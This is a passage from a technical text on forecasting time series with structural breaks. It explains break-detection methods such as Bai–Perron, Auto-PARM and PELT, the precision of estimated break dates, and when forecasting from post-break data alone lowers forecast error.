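The same holds for a change in the order of differencing. A global model with $d = 1$ and no moving average term suits a series that has turned into a random walk, because its forecast does not depend on the earlier data. If a random walk has become stationary, that model differences unnecessarily, and its MSFE can be up to twice the attainable value at long horizons. Setting $d = 0$ for the whole sample does not fully solve the problem, since the old random walk observations still push the estimated coefficient towards 1.

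## How the number and dates of breaks are estimated

The calculations so far mostly took the break dates as known. Usually the forecaster has to estimate from the series itself how many breaks there were, when they occurred and which model suits each segment. Most methods choose all of these together, by minimizing total misfit plus a penalty:

$$\min_{m,\;T_1<\dots<T_m}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m+1} C(T_{j-1}+1,\;T_j)\;+\;\text{penalty} .$$

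Here $C(s,t)$ is the misfit of the best model for observations $s$ to $t$, measured by the sum of squared residuals or the negative log-likelihood. The penalty grows with the number of breaks and parameters. Without the penalty, the search would keep adding breaks, because splitting a segment almost always improves the fit to past data.

Trying every possible split is rarely feasible. A series of 200 observations can be cut at three dates in about 1.3 million ways, and at ten dates in about $2\times10^{16}$ ways. But all of these splits are drawn from the same 20,100 possible segments, since a segment is defined by its first and last observations. Efficient methods compute the misfit of each segment once and reuse it.

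### Bai and Perron's least-squares search

The standard method in econometrics comes from Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, who published it in 1998 and described its computation in 2003. It applies to linear regressions, including autoregressions. The misfit is the sum of squared residuals. Let $S_r(t)$ be the lowest sum that $r$ breaks can achieve for the first $t$ observations. Then $S_0(t) = C(1,t)$ and

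$$S_r(t) = \min_{s<t}\ \big[\,S_{r-1}(s) + C(s+1,t)\,\big] .$$

If the last segment starts after observation $s$, the best placement of the earlier breaks does not depend on the data after $s$. Dynamic programming therefore finds the best single break in the first $t$ observations, for every $t$, then uses those results to find the best pair, and so on. This gives the exact minimum of the fitting criterion for each number of breaks.

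The analyst also sets a minimum segment length, often 15 percent of the sample, because a regression on a handful of observations can fit them almost perfectly by chance. With 200 observations, a 15 percent minimum is 30 observations, which allows at most five breaks. The last segment must also have at least 30 observations, so if a break occurred ten observations before the forecast origin, the method can't date it correctly, even though recent breaks matter most for a forecast.

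One way to choose the number of breaks is to compare the best split for each $m$ by an information criterion. The other is to test for breaks in sequence. The analyst first tests for one break against none. If there is one, the analyst tests each of the two resulting segments for a further break, and continues until no segment has a significant break. As with unit-root tests, the critical values must be stricter because the analyst searches for the break date. For a change in one coefficient at the 5 percent level, with each segment at least 15 percent of the sample, the critical value is about 8.6, compared with 3.8 when the date is known in advance.

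The sequence of tests can stop too early if two breaks cancel out, for example if the mean rises and later returns to its old level. Adding a single break then improves the fit very little, so the first test may not detect a break. Bai and Perron therefore also proposed a test of no breaks against an unknown number of breaks. The least-squares search is also not designed to detect breaks in the innovation variance, because allowing only the variance to change does not lower the sum of squared residuals.

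### Auto-PARM and description length

Auto-PARM, short for automatic piecewise autoregressive modelling, is a 2006 method by Davis, Lee and Rodriguez-Yam that does allow for variance breaks. It chooses the breaks and the autoregressive order of each segment together, using the minimum description length (MDL) principle. The best model under this principle is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data, counting both the model and its residuals. Davis (2012), in *Detection of Structural Breaks and Outliers in Time Series*, sets out the formula. With $n_j = T_j - T_{j-1}$ for the length of segment $j$, it is

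$$\log m + (m+1)\log T + \sum_{j=1}^{m+1}\log p_j + \sum_{j=1}^{m+1}\frac{p_j+2}{2}\log n_j + \sum_{j=1}^{m+1}\frac{n_j}{2}\log(2\pi\hat\sigma_j^2),$$

where $\log 0$ counts as zero.

| Term | What it describes |
|---|---|
| $\log m$ | number of breaks |
| $(m+1)\log T$ | break dates |
| $\sum\log p_j$ | autoregressive order of each segment |
| $\sum\frac{p_j+2}{2}\log n_j$ | coefficients, constant and variance of each segment |
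| $\sum\frac{n_j}{2}\log(2\pi\hat\sigma_j^2)$ | residuals |

The last term is essentially the negative log-likelihood, and the others form the penalty. Each parameter adds $\frac12\log n_j$ to the penalty because an estimate from $n_j$ observations is accurate only to about $1/\sqrt{n_j}$, so there is no point in recording it more precisely.

The formula implies a minimum size for a break that the method will report. For 1,000 independent observations with variance 1 and one jump in the mean, adding the break raises the penalty by $\log n_1 + \log n_2$. Leaving it out raises the estimated variance from 1 to about $1 + w(1-w)\delta^2$, where $w$ is the share of observations after the jump and $\delta$ is its size. Setting the two effects equal gives the smallest jump for which the method adds a break, ignoring sampling noise.

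| Observations after the jump | Smallest jump, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.37 |

The method detects a jump ten observations before the forecast origin only if the jump is about four times as large as the smallest one it can detect in the middle of the sample.

Auto-PARM searches for the minimum with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. The program writes each candidate model as a string with one number for every observation. The number is the order of the autoregression that starts at that observation, or −1 if no segment starts there. In Davis's example with 20 observations, the string has a 2 in position 1, a 0 in positions 6 and 11, a 3 in position 15 and −1 everywhere else. This string represents an AR(2) on observations 1 to 5, segments of order 0 on observations 6 to 10 and 11 to 14, and an AR(3) on observations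 15 to 20.

The search starts from about 200 random strings. To make a new string, the program either combines two existing strings, taking each number from one parent or the other with equal probability, or randomly alters one existing string. Strings with shorter descriptions are more likely to become parents. The program repeats this until the results stop improving or it reaches a set number of generations. It usually gets close to the shortest description but, unlike dynamic programming, is not guaranteed to find it.

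The method used to estimate the innovation variance $\sigma_j^2$ has a surprisingly large effect on the estimated number of breaks. *On Consistency of Minimum Description Length Model Selection for Piecewise Autoregressions* (Davis, Hancock and Yao, 2015) compares two methods. Conditional maximum likelihood, which is least squares here, uses the observations just before the segment as starting values. The Yule–Walker method uses only autocovariances computed from pairs of observations inside the segment. Both methods give nearly the same coefficients in long samples.

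When the true process is an AR($p$) without breaks, each false break adds about $\frac{p+4}{2}\log T$ to the penalty. With conditional likelihood, false breaks improve the fit only by an amount of order $\log\log T$, so the method finds no breaks in a long enough series. With Yule–Walker estimates, some terms no longer cancel, and the probability of finding a false break need not go to zero as the series grows. The formula in Davis's 2012 presentation used Yule–Walker estimates, so software that follows it closely may have this problem.

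### PELT and current software

If the penalty is a fixed amount $\beta$ per segment, dynamic programming can choose the number of breaks and their dates in a single pass. Let $F(t)$ be the lowest penalized total for the first $t$ observations, with $F(0)=0$. Then

$$F(t) = \min_{0\le s<t}\ \big[\,F(s) + C(s+1,t) + \beta\,\big] .$$

The table applies this to five observations, using a constant mean in each segment, the sum of squared residuals as misfit and $\beta = 5$.

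| $t$ | $y_t$ | $F(t)$ | Best date for the last break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | none |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | none |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 14 | 3 |

At $t=4$, a single segment has a misfit of 29 and a total of 34. A break after observation 3 lowers the total to $7 + 0 + 5 = 12$. At $t=5$ the same break is still best, with a total of $7 + 2 + 5 = 14$, so the method splits the series into (2, 4, 3) and (9, 11).

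PELT (pruned exact linear time), which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley introduced in 2012, speeds up the search by discarding dates that can no longer be the best choice for the last break. It discards $s$ if $F(s) + C(s+1,t) > F(t)$, because from then on a last break at $t$ will always be better than one at $s$. In the example, at $t=4$ the left side is 29 for $s=0$, about 25.7 for $s=1$ and 25 for $s=2$. All three exceed $F(4)=12$, so at $t=5$ the program needs to check only breaks after observations 3 and 4. Pruning does not change the answer. The expected computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the series if new breaks keep occurring as the series gets longer. If there are few breaks, pruning may save little time.

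The R package fastcpd applies this search to many kinds of models, including ARIMA. Li and Zhang (2024) point out in *fastcpd* that fitting the segments can take more time than the search. For many models, the time to fit a segment grows with its length, so the total can grow with the cube of the number of observations. To avoid refitting each segment from scratch when it gains an observation, the package adjusts the previous estimates by one step and uses the result to approximate the misfit. This approximation is worst for short segments, so users can set a length up to which segments are fitted exactly.

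The package offers three penalties: the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a modified BIC (the default), and a version of MDL. Their size depends on $d$, the number of parameters per segment. The table shows how much one break must raise the log-likelihood to be accepted for an AR(1) with a constant ($d=3$) and 200 observations.

| Penalty | Break halfway | Break 20 observations before the end |
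|---|---|---|
| BIC | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Modified BIC | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| MDL | 16.1 | 13.9 |

If there is no break, splitting at a date fixed in advance raises the log-likelihood by about 1.5 on average. Searching over all dates raises it by more, which is why the penalties are much larger than 1.5. The BIC penalty is the same wherever the break is. The other two are lower when the last segment is short, because they penalize a parameter less when it is estimated from fewer observations. The package's MDL penalty is about 44 percent higher than the corresponding terms in Auto-PARM because the package uses base-2 logarithms for the penalty but natural logarithms for the log-likelihood. Two analysts who both report using MDL may therefore find different numbers of breaks in the same data.

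### Why ARMA segments are harder

All these searches assume that the misfit of a segment does not depend on how the rest of the series is divided. In an autoregression this is true, because the model predicts each value from earlier observations, which are the same wherever the breaks are. With a moving average term it is not. In an ARMA(1,1) model, the program computes residuals one after another:

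$$e_t = y_t - c - \phi y_{t-1} - \theta e_{t-1} .$$

Calculating the first residual after a break requires the last residual before it, which depends on the previous segment's parameter estimates. Moving an earlier break changes those estimates and therefore the misfit of the next segment.

A simple remedy is to set the residual before each segment to zero. If its true value was $u$, the $k$th residual in the segment has an error of $(-\theta)^k u$, and these errors add $u^2\theta^2/(1-\theta^2)$ to the expected sum of squares. This is $0.33u^2$ for $\theta = 0.5$ and $4.3u^2$ for $\theta = 0.9$. Since $u$ is an ordinary innovation, the log-likelihood falls by only about 2 on average even when $\theta = 0.9$, compared with a penalty of about 10 for a break. The approximation matters more if a segment is short and $\theta$ is close to 1 or −1.

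Davis and Yau (2013), in *Consistency of minimum description length model selection for piecewise stationary time series*, instead compute a segment's residuals by applying its parameters to all earlier observations, including any from other regimes. The misfit then depends only on the data and the segment's own parameters, so the criterion is again a sum of one term per segment. They prove that under certain conditions this approximation still leads to the right number of breaks, the right relative dates and the right orders as the sample grows. The conditions include that each segment is stationary and makes up at least a fixed share of the sample.

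Their proof must also cover ARMA models with redundant terms. If $\theta = -\phi$, the two parts of an ARMA(1,1) cancel and the model describes pure noise, whatever the value of $\phi$. The data then cannot determine $\phi$, and the usual theory of maximum likelihood does not apply. This problem arises easily in a search, because the program fits the same orders to many segments and some of them need fewer terms. ARMA models also take more computing than autoregressions, because least squares gives the coefficients of an autoregression directly, while an ARMA model requires a numerical search for every segment and every combination of orders.

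Analysts can avoid much of this by searching with autoregressions and fitting ARMA models only after they have settled the dates. An autoregression with enough lags can approximate a moving average term. Davis reports that even if the segments are not autoregressions, fitting autoregressions of order $p^*$ gives the right number of breaks in large samples, provided that each break changes the variance or an autocovariance at one of the first $p^*$ lags. To forecast, analysts need to refit only the last segment. But autoregressions may need more parameters. In a segment of 50 observations, the MDL penalty for the parameters of an ARMA(1,1) is 7.8, and for those of an AR(4) it is 11.7. A search with autoregressions is therefore more likely to miss a short segment.

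Differencing can also make likelihood comparisons unfair. Suppose one model for a segment of 50 observations uses the raw values and another uses their changes. Software usually computes the first likelihood from 50 numbers and the second from 49. At $\sigma=1$, each number adds about 1.4 to the negative log-likelihood, so the differenced model gets an advantage of that size from omitting one number. Measuring the same series in units a thousand times smaller raises the advantage to 8.3, so a change of units could change which model is chosen. A fair comparison requires both models to predict the same observations from the same starting values.

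Using one value of $d$ for all segments is simpler. In fastcpd, the user supplies a single order $(p,d,q)$, and the algorithm searches for changes in the parameters. But the choice of $d$ determines which breaks the search can find. Differencing turns a jump in the level of a series into a single unusual value, so a search with $d=1$ will probably miss the jump or treat it as an outlier. Choosing $d$ with a unit-root test before the search does not solve this problem, because level shifts distort those tests.

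Seasonal differencing can turn one level shift into two breaks, as an example from Davis shows. The data are monthly deaths and serious injuries on British roads from 1975 to 1984. Casualties fell by about 373 a month when a seat-belt law came into force in February 1983, which Davis places at observation 99. Subtracting the value from a year earlier turned this lasting fall into a 12-month dip, from observation 99 to 110. Auto-PARM found two breaks, dating the start of the dip exactly and its end two months early.

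### Detection in simulated series

Davis tested Auto-PARM on an artificial piecewise ARMA series of 1,024 observations, with breaks after observations 512 and 768. The method found both dates exactly. It approximated the first segment, an ARMA(1,1) process, with an AR(4) model and fitted AR models of orders 1 and 2 to the other two segments. This was a single series with large changes, so the result is little evidence of how often the method succeeds.

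Davis applied the same search and penalty to repeated simulations of a related model, GARCH, in which the variance of each observation depends on the size of recent observations and on recent variances. Each simulated series had 1,000 observations and one change in the GARCH parameters. When the change raised the long-run variance from 1 to 1.33, the method found exactly one break in 19 percent of the runs and none in 80 percent. A competing method found one break in 24 percent.

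A much larger change, which raised the long-run variance twelvefold, was easy to find. The table shows the estimated dates.

| True date | Mean estimate | Median estimate | Standard deviation | Share of runs that found the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.6 | 50 | 11.7 | 98% |
| 250 | 251.2 | 250 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 500 | 501.2 | 502 | 4.8 | 98% |

The estimated dates are close to the true ones on average, but their standard deviation is more than twice as large when only 50 observations precede the break. Estimates of a break close to the forecast origin are also likely to be less reliable, because the regime after the break has few observations. These experiments concern changes in variance, so the exact rates do not apply to changes in ARMA coefficients.

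Searches can also report breaks where none occurred. In another simulated series, an AR(2) with 1,024 observations, the first coefficient rose smoothly from 0.4 to 1.2. Auto-PARM fitted three segments, with first coefficients of 0.37, 0.82 and 1.08. The last estimate is below the final true value of 1.2 because it averages over the last 410 observations. Ng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference for Multiple Change-points in Piecewise Locally Stationary Time Series*, cite a similar case in which a piecewise stationary model needed far too many breaks to describe earthquake records.

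Outliers can also produce false breaks. Davis simulated 256 observations with breaks at 128 and 192 and unusually large innovations at 16, 32 and 48. Auto-PARM estimated a false break at 52, just after the third outlier. An extended version that allows for outliers identified all three outliers and dated the two real breaks to within about five observations.

### Why a longer series does not make a break date more exact

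More observations improve the estimated date of a break of fixed size only up to a point. Data from long before and after the break help estimate the parameters of the two regimes, but only observations close to the break show when one regime ended and the other began.

Suppose the mean of an independent normal series jumps by $\delta$, and both means and the variance $\sigma^2$ are already known. Putting the break $k$ observations too late assigns $k$ observations to the wrong regime. This lowers the log-likelihood by

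$$\frac{k\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\ \text{on average, with a standard deviation of}\ \frac{\sqrt{k}\,\delta}{\sigma} .$$

Suppose the mean of a series rises by $\delta$ at a single break, and the errors are independent and normal with known standard deviation $\sigma$. The log-likelihood at the true break date minus that at a date $k$ observations away has mean $k\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{k}\,\delta/\sigma$. If $\delta = \sigma$ and $k = 4$, both equal 2, so there is a 16 percent chance that the wrong date fits better than the true one. Neither expression depends on the length of the series. As the candidate date moves away from the true break in either direction, the log-likelihood follows a random walk that falls on average, and the estimated date is where it is highest. The distribution of that highest point's location gives the probability that the estimate is exactly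 right in a long series.

| Jump in the mean, in standard deviations | Probability of the exact date |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 86% |

For small jumps, about 95 percent of the estimates fall within $11\sigma^2/\delta^2$ observations of the true date, where $\delta$ is the size of the jump and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. This range is 11 observations for a jump of one standard deviation and 44 for a jump of half a standard deviation. An error of 44 observations makes the estimate almost useless in a series of 100. In a series of 10,000, the same error is small relative to the sample, but it still puts 44 observations in the wrong regime.

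In an autoregression, the precision of an estimated break date depends on how much the break changes the one-step forecast. If $\phi = 0.8$, $\sigma = 1$ and a change in the constant eventually moves the mean by 3, the constant itself changes by only 0.6. The 95 percent range for the break date therefore extends about 31 observations on either side of the estimate. The section "What misplaced, missed and false breaks cost" explains how dating errors affect forecasts.

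Davis and Yau show that the date error grows more slowly than any power of the sample size. They also show that including a few observations from the neighbouring regime does not slow the convergence of the parameter estimates in long segments. Ng and colleagues prove a stronger result for autoregressions whose coefficients may drift between breaks. When a coefficient or the variance jumps, the date error, measured in observations, stays bounded as the sample grows, and its distribution is again that of the position of the highest point of a two-sided random walk. If a coefficient only starts to drift in a new direction, the date error grows with the square root of the sample size, because the regimes on either side are almost identical at first.

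### Intervals and evidence spread over adjacent dates

An estimated break date is often wrong by several observations, so it helps to report an interval. Ng and colleagues construct one by simulation. They estimate the break date and the models on both sides of it, simulate many series from these models with the break at the estimated date, and estimate the date again in each series. If 95 percent of the new estimates fall between 3 observations before the simulated break and 8 after it, the interval runs from 8 observations before the original estimate to 3 after it. The interval can be asymmetric because the start of one regime may be easier to recognize than the end of the other.

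They prove that in large samples these intervals contain the true date as often as intended. The result assumes that the method has found the right number of breaks, so the interval does not account for the possibility that the break never happened. The result also depends on the window the procedure uses to look for candidate dates. They suggest 100 observations on each side for a series of 1,000. This rules out breaks in the last 100 observations, so the method is better suited to dating older breaks than to finding one just before the forecast origin.

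Bayesian methods can jointly express uncertainty about whether and when a break happened. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, 2026) starts with a regression that contains a possible level shift at almost every date. Each shift has an indicator variable that is 0 before its date and 1 from then on. The method estimates the probability that each indicator belongs in the model. The indicators for two neighbouring dates differ in only one observation, so the data provide little evidence for choosing between them. The paper shows that, for a shift of fixed size, the exact date cannot be recovered with certainty however much data there is, which is consistent with the random walk argument.

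The evidence for a single break may be spread over several dates. Suppose the probability of a break is 0.35 in one year and 0.40 in the next, and the two breaks never appear in the model together. A rule that requires a probability above 0.5 for a single year reports no break, although the probability of a break in one of the two years is 0.75. Konrad and colleagues add up the evidence over short windows. They set higher thresholds for wider windows, which are more likely to contain a break by chance and are less informative. By default, the threshold is 0.5 for one date, 0.67 for two and 0.83 for three, and the method reports no single window longer than three dates. In the example, 0.75 is above the threshold for two dates, so the method reports a break in the two-year window.

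The Bayesian method was tested against an established procedure that selects indicators by repeated significance tests. Each setting used 100 artificial panels of ten series, with 30 observations per series. When four of the ten series had one break each, the two methods did about equally well. When eight had breaks, and four of those had two, the Bayesian method was clearly more accurate. For most break sizes in this second setting, more than half of its false detections were only one period away from a real break. Counting these as plain errors understates the method's accuracy, since most of them are real breaks with slightly wrong dates.

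The paper also applies both methods to carbon dioxide emissions from road transport in 15 European countries from 1995 to 2018. The Bayesian method dated a fall in Austria to 1997, but could only place one in France between 2002 and 2005. These models allow for shifts in the level of a regression and do not include ARIMA dynamics. If the errors are strongly autocorrelated, a run of high or low values can look like a shift, so a forecaster would have to model the autocorrelation before relying on the probabilities.

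## When using only post-break data lowers forecast error

If the forecaster knows the exact date of the last break, the choice of window depends only on bias and variance.

### One hundred observations and a known break

Take a series of 100 observations that fluctuates independently around its mean with variance 1, and let the mean shift by $\delta$ after observation 60. The post-break forecast is the average of the last 40 values. It has no bias and an estimation variance of $1/40$. The full-sample forecast averages all 100 values, 60 of which fluctuate around the old mean, so it has a bias of $0.6\delta$ and an estimation variance of $1/100$:

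$$\text{MSFE}_{\text{post}} = 1 + 0.025, \qquad \text{MSFE}_{\text{full}} = 1 + 0.36\,\delta^2 + 0.01 .$$

The two are equal when $0.36\,\delta^2 = 0.015$, which gives a shift of about 0.20. The table also shows the best window, which may include some of the 60 old observations.

| Shift $\delta$ | Full-sample MSFE | Post-break MSFE | Old observations in the best window | MSFE of the best window |
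|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.010 | 1.025 | 60 | 1.010 |
| 0.1 | 1.014 | 1.025 | 60 | 1.014 |
| 0.2 | 1.024 | 1.025 | 18 | 1.021 |
| 0.3 | 1.042 | 1.025 | 6 | 1.023 |
| 0.5 | 1.100 | 1.025 | 2 | 1.024 |
| 1.0 | 1.370 | 1.025 | 1 | 1.025 |

A shift of 0.5 is only half the standard deviation of the noise, but ignoring it raises the MSFE by 7 percent. An unnecessary split adds at most 0.015 to the MSFE here, because 40 observations are plenty for estimating a single mean. With only five observations after the break, it would add 0.19. The increase from ignoring a shift grows with the square of the shift.

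Adding a few pre-break observations to the post-break data can lower forecast error even when using the full sample would raise it. The squared bias grows with the square of the pre-break share of the window, so it is tiny at first, whereas the estimation variance starts to fall immediately. The gain is small, though. At $\delta = 0.5$, the best window lowers the MSFE by less than 0.001 compared with using only post-break data.

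### The break-even rule

With $n_1$ observations before the break and $n_2$ after it, the full-sample forecast is at least as accurate as the post-break forecast if

$$\zeta = \frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2\left(\dfrac{1}{n_1} + \dfrac{1}{n_2}\right)} \le 1 .$$

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two segment averages, so $\zeta$ is the square of the standardized break size. Splitting lowers the MSFE when the true shift is larger than the standard error with which the data can measure it. In the example that standard error is 0.204. The difference between the two MSFEs also depends on $\zeta$:

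$$\text{MSFE}_{\text{full}} - \text{MSFE}_{\text{post}} = \frac{\sigma^2 n_1}{n_2\,(n_1+n_2)}\,(\zeta - 1) .$$

For a series of 100 observations, the break-even shift is 0.20 standard deviations of the noise if 50 observations follow the break, 0.25 if 20 do, 0.33 if 10 do and 0.46 if only 5 do. A longer history before the break lowers the break-even shift only a little. With 1,000 observations before the break and 40 after, it is 0.16.

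Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, derive the rule for regressions with several predictors. Let $x$ be the list of predictor values that enter the forecast, and let $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ be the coefficients before and after the break. If the predictors behave in the same way in both regimes, then in large samples

$$\zeta = \frac{\left[x'(\beta_1 - \beta_2)\right]^2}{x'\left[\text{Var}(\hat\beta_1) + \text{Var}(\hat\beta_2)\right]x} ,$$

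and the full sample is again at least as good when $\zeta \le 1$. For a constant mean, $x$ is simply 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. They extend the rule to a wide class of models that includes autoregressions, where $x$ contains the latest values of the series.

The forecaster has to estimate $\zeta$ from the data because the true shift is unknown. The estimate is too high by about 1 on average, because noise alone makes the two segment averages differ. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with a possible shift in the mean after 250 of 500 observations. Its method measures how much worse the 500-observation average fits the latest 250 values than their own average does. This equals a quarter of the squared difference between the two segment averages. If the mean has not shifted and the variance is $\sigma^2$ throughout, this quantity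 averages $\sigma^2/500$, which equals the reduction in estimation variance from including the older half. The method therefore discards the older half only if the difference in fit exceeds a threshold.

Boot and Pick turn their rule into a statistical test of whether the true $\zeta$ is above 1. At the 5 percent level, its critical value for the estimated $\zeta$ is 7.00, compared with 3.84 for an ordinary test for a break at a known date. In the 100-observation example, the estimated shift must exceed 0.54 to be significant in their test and 0.40 in the ordinary test.

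An estimated shift of 0.45 is therefore significant evidence of a break, but not significant evidence that splitting will reduce the MSFE. The best guess is still that splitting will reduce it, because the estimated $\zeta$ is 4.9, or about 3.9 after subtracting the average excess of 1. A forecaster who follows the test splits only when the evidence is strong, which suits someone who worries more about false breaks than missed ones. The break-even size is larger if the forecaster must also estimate the break date (see "What misplaced, missed and false breaks cost").

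### Why a break in the parameters need not change the forecast

The numerator of $\zeta$ contains the change in the forecast, $x'(\beta_1-\beta_2)$, and not the change in the coefficients themselves. In an AR(1) the change in the forecast is

$$(c_1 - c_2) + (\phi_1 - \phi_2)\,y_T ,$$

and the two parts can cancel. Suppose the AR(1) with $c = 2$ and $\phi = 0.8$ changes to one with $c = 5$ and $\phi = 0.5$. Both have a mean of 10. If the latest observation is 10, both models forecast 10, although their coefficients are very different. If the latest observation is 13, the old model forecasts 12.4 and the new one 11.5.

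The same break can therefore justify a split at one forecast origin and not at another. Let $\phi$ fall from 0.8 to 0.6 while the mean stays the same, again with 60 observations before the break and 40 after it. If the latest value lies $s$ standard deviations from the mean, the large-sample formula gives roughly

$$\zeta \approx \frac{1.9\,s^2}{1+s^2} .$$

This exceeds 1 only if the latest value is more than about one standard deviation from the mean. Closer to the mean, the full-sample model is expected to forecast better, even though its coefficient is wrong. Standard break tests compare the coefficients and do not use the latest value, so they cannot show which model is expected to forecast better.

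### When older data help in a regression

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, study a regression with one break at a known date. They show that the best window contains a larger share of pre-break observations under three conditions:

- the change in the coefficients is small;
- the error variance rises at the break;
- the post-break period is short.

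The proof assumes strictly exogenous predictors, which are independent of all past, present and future errors. Under this assumption, starting the window earlier never reduces the squared bias, but it does reduce the estimation variance if the old errors are no noisier than the new ones.

They also derive the best share of old observations. For a shift in a constant mean, with noise variances $\sigma_1^2$ before the break and $\sigma_2^2$ after it, the formula becomes

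$$\alpha^* = \frac{1-\psi}{2\left(n_2\,\delta^2/\sigma_2^2 - \psi\right)}, \qquad \psi = \frac{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_2^2} .$$

The formula applies when its result lies between 0 and 1 and enough old data exist. In the 100-observation example with $\delta = 0.5$, the variance is constant, so $\psi = 0$ and the best share is 5 percent, or about two old observations. If the noise before the break had half the standard deviation of the noise after it, the share would rise to 8 percent. If it had twice the variance, the share would be zero, because the first old observation would add as much noise as it averages out.

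A constant mean is a very simple model, but the trade-off looks much the same with a random predictor. Pesaran and Timmermann give an exact result for one normally distributed predictor with mean zero and variance $\omega^2$, whose coefficient changes by $\Delta$. If the window has $v$ observations, $v_1$ of them from before the break, then

$$\text{MSFE} = \sigma^2 + \omega^2\Delta^2\,\frac{v_1(v_1+2)}{v(v+2)} + \frac{\sigma^2}{v-2} .$$

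With $\sigma = \omega = 1$ and the break after 60 of 100 observations, the full sample and the post-break data give the same forecast error at $\Delta = 0.21$, almost the same value as in the constant-mean example. Very short windows are dangerous because of the last term, which equals $\sigma^2/3$ with five observations, whereas the usual large-sample approximation gives $\sigma^2/5$.

When there are several breaks, the error can rise and then fall as the window grows. Suppose the mean is 10 for 40 observations, 11 for the next 20, and 10 again for the last 40, with a noise variance of 1. The post-break forecast has an MSFE of 1.025. Including the middle segment raises the MSFE to 1.128, but using the full sample lowers it to 1.05 because the oldest data have the same mean as the latest data. Pesaran and Timmermann similarly distinguish parameters that keep moving in one direction, which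 make early data less useful, from parameters that return to earlier values.

### The small-sample bias of autoregressions

An autoregression violates strict exogeneity because its predictor $y_{t-1}$ depends on the innovation $\varepsilon_{t-1}$ and all earlier ones. As a result, least squares underestimates the coefficient of a persistent series in small samples. In a short window, such a series may spend most of its time on one side of its true mean. But the fitted mean lies in the middle of the observed values, so the series seems to return to its mean faster than it does.

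In their earlier study of autoregressions, Pesaran and Timmermann measured this bias by simulation. For an AR(1) with a constant and a true coefficient of 0.9, the average estimate was too low by 0.37 with ten observations, 0.20 with 20, 0.08 with 50 and 0.04 with 100. With only ten post-break observations, the estimated coefficient of this very persistent series therefore averaged about 0.53. A common approximation for the bias is $-(1+3\phi)/n$, where $\phi$ is the true coefficient and $n$ is the number of observations.

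Old data can reduce this bias or add to it, depending on the direction of the break. The table shows the average error in the estimated coefficient for different numbers of old observations.

| Change in $\phi$ | Post-break observations | No old data | 5 old | 10 old | 100 old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.6 | 10 | −0.226 | −0.036 | +0.040 | +0.250 |
| 0.9 to 0.6 | 100 | −0.028 | +0.011 | +0.036 | +0.200 |
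| 0.6 to 0.9 | 10 | −0.392 | −0.317 | −0.286 | −0.276 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 100 | −0.041 | −0.045 | −0.048 | −0.100 |

When persistence falls, including old data pushes the estimate up, offsetting the downward small-sample bias. Even with 100 post-break observations, adding three pre-break observations reduced the bias from −0.028 to −0.003. When persistence rises, the old data and the small-sample bias both push the estimate down. Old data still help if the post-break period is very short, because an estimate from only ten observations is even further below the new coefficient of 0.9 than the old coefficient of 0.6 is.

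A forecast can be unbiased even when the estimated coefficients are biased. Pesaran and Timmermann prove that forecast errors average zero after a break in the autoregressive coefficients, the innovation variance or both, as long as the mean of the series stays the same. The result holds for any estimation window if the innovations have a symmetric distribution and the expected error is finite.

The proof uses symmetry. If every innovation had the opposite sign, every deviation of the series from its mean would also change sign. Least squares estimates the coefficients from squares and products of these deviations, so the estimates would stay the same, and the forecast errors would keep their size but change sign. The original and sign-reversed histories are equally likely, so the errors average to zero. This argument still holds when $\phi$ or $\sigma^2$ changes, but not when the mean changes,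 because the two histories are then no longer mirror images around a single mean.

The fitted constant makes this cancellation possible. If the mean is 10 and the estimated $\phi$ is too low by 0.37 on average, the estimated constant is too high by 3.7 on average. The two errors offset each other when the series is at its mean. The forecast is too low on average when the latest value is above the mean, and too high when it is below. Old data that bring the estimated coefficient closer to its true value reduce these errors, even though the average error across all forecast origins is zero with or without them.

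### Experiments with breaks in persistence

Pesaran and Timmermann then measured forecast accuracy by simulating an AR(1) with normal innovations 50,000 times in each setting and fitting it by least squares, with 10 to 100 observations after a known break and zero to 100 before it. They reported results averaged over all the values the series might have at the forecast origin, and results with the latest value fixed at one innovation standard deviation above the mean. The table shows root mean squared forecast errors with 30 post-break observations. A forecaster who knew the true parameters would have an error of 1.

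| Change in $\phi$ | Latest value | No old data | 10 old | 100 old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0.9) | Averaged | 1.051 | 1.037 | 1.009 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | Averaged | 1.048 | 1.046 | 1.163 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | Averaged | 1.044 | 1.042 | 1.162 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | Fixed | 1.086 | 1.057 | 1.068 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Fixed | 1.087 | 1.050 | 1.029 |
| 0.9 to 0.6 | Fixed | 1.039 | 1.032 | 1.036 |

After the large rise in the coefficient from 0.3 to 0.9, adding 100 old observations increased the averaged error from 1.048 to 1.163 but reduced the error at the fixed value from 1.086 to 1.068. The break-even rule explains much of this difference. A series with a coefficient of 0.9 has a standard deviation of 2.3, so the fixed value lies less than half a standard deviation from the mean, where a wrong coefficient adds little error. The averaged results include forecast origins much further from the mean.

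The results for the fixed value probably overstate the error of short windows. In the simulations, the estimation data did not have to end at the fixed value. A real window ends at the latest observation, so its fitted mean tends to be close to that observation. With ten post-break observations and no old data, the error after the rise from 0.3 to 0.9 was 1.344 at the fixed value and 1.129 on average. The averaged results are a better guide for a forecaster who must choose one policy for many forecast origins.

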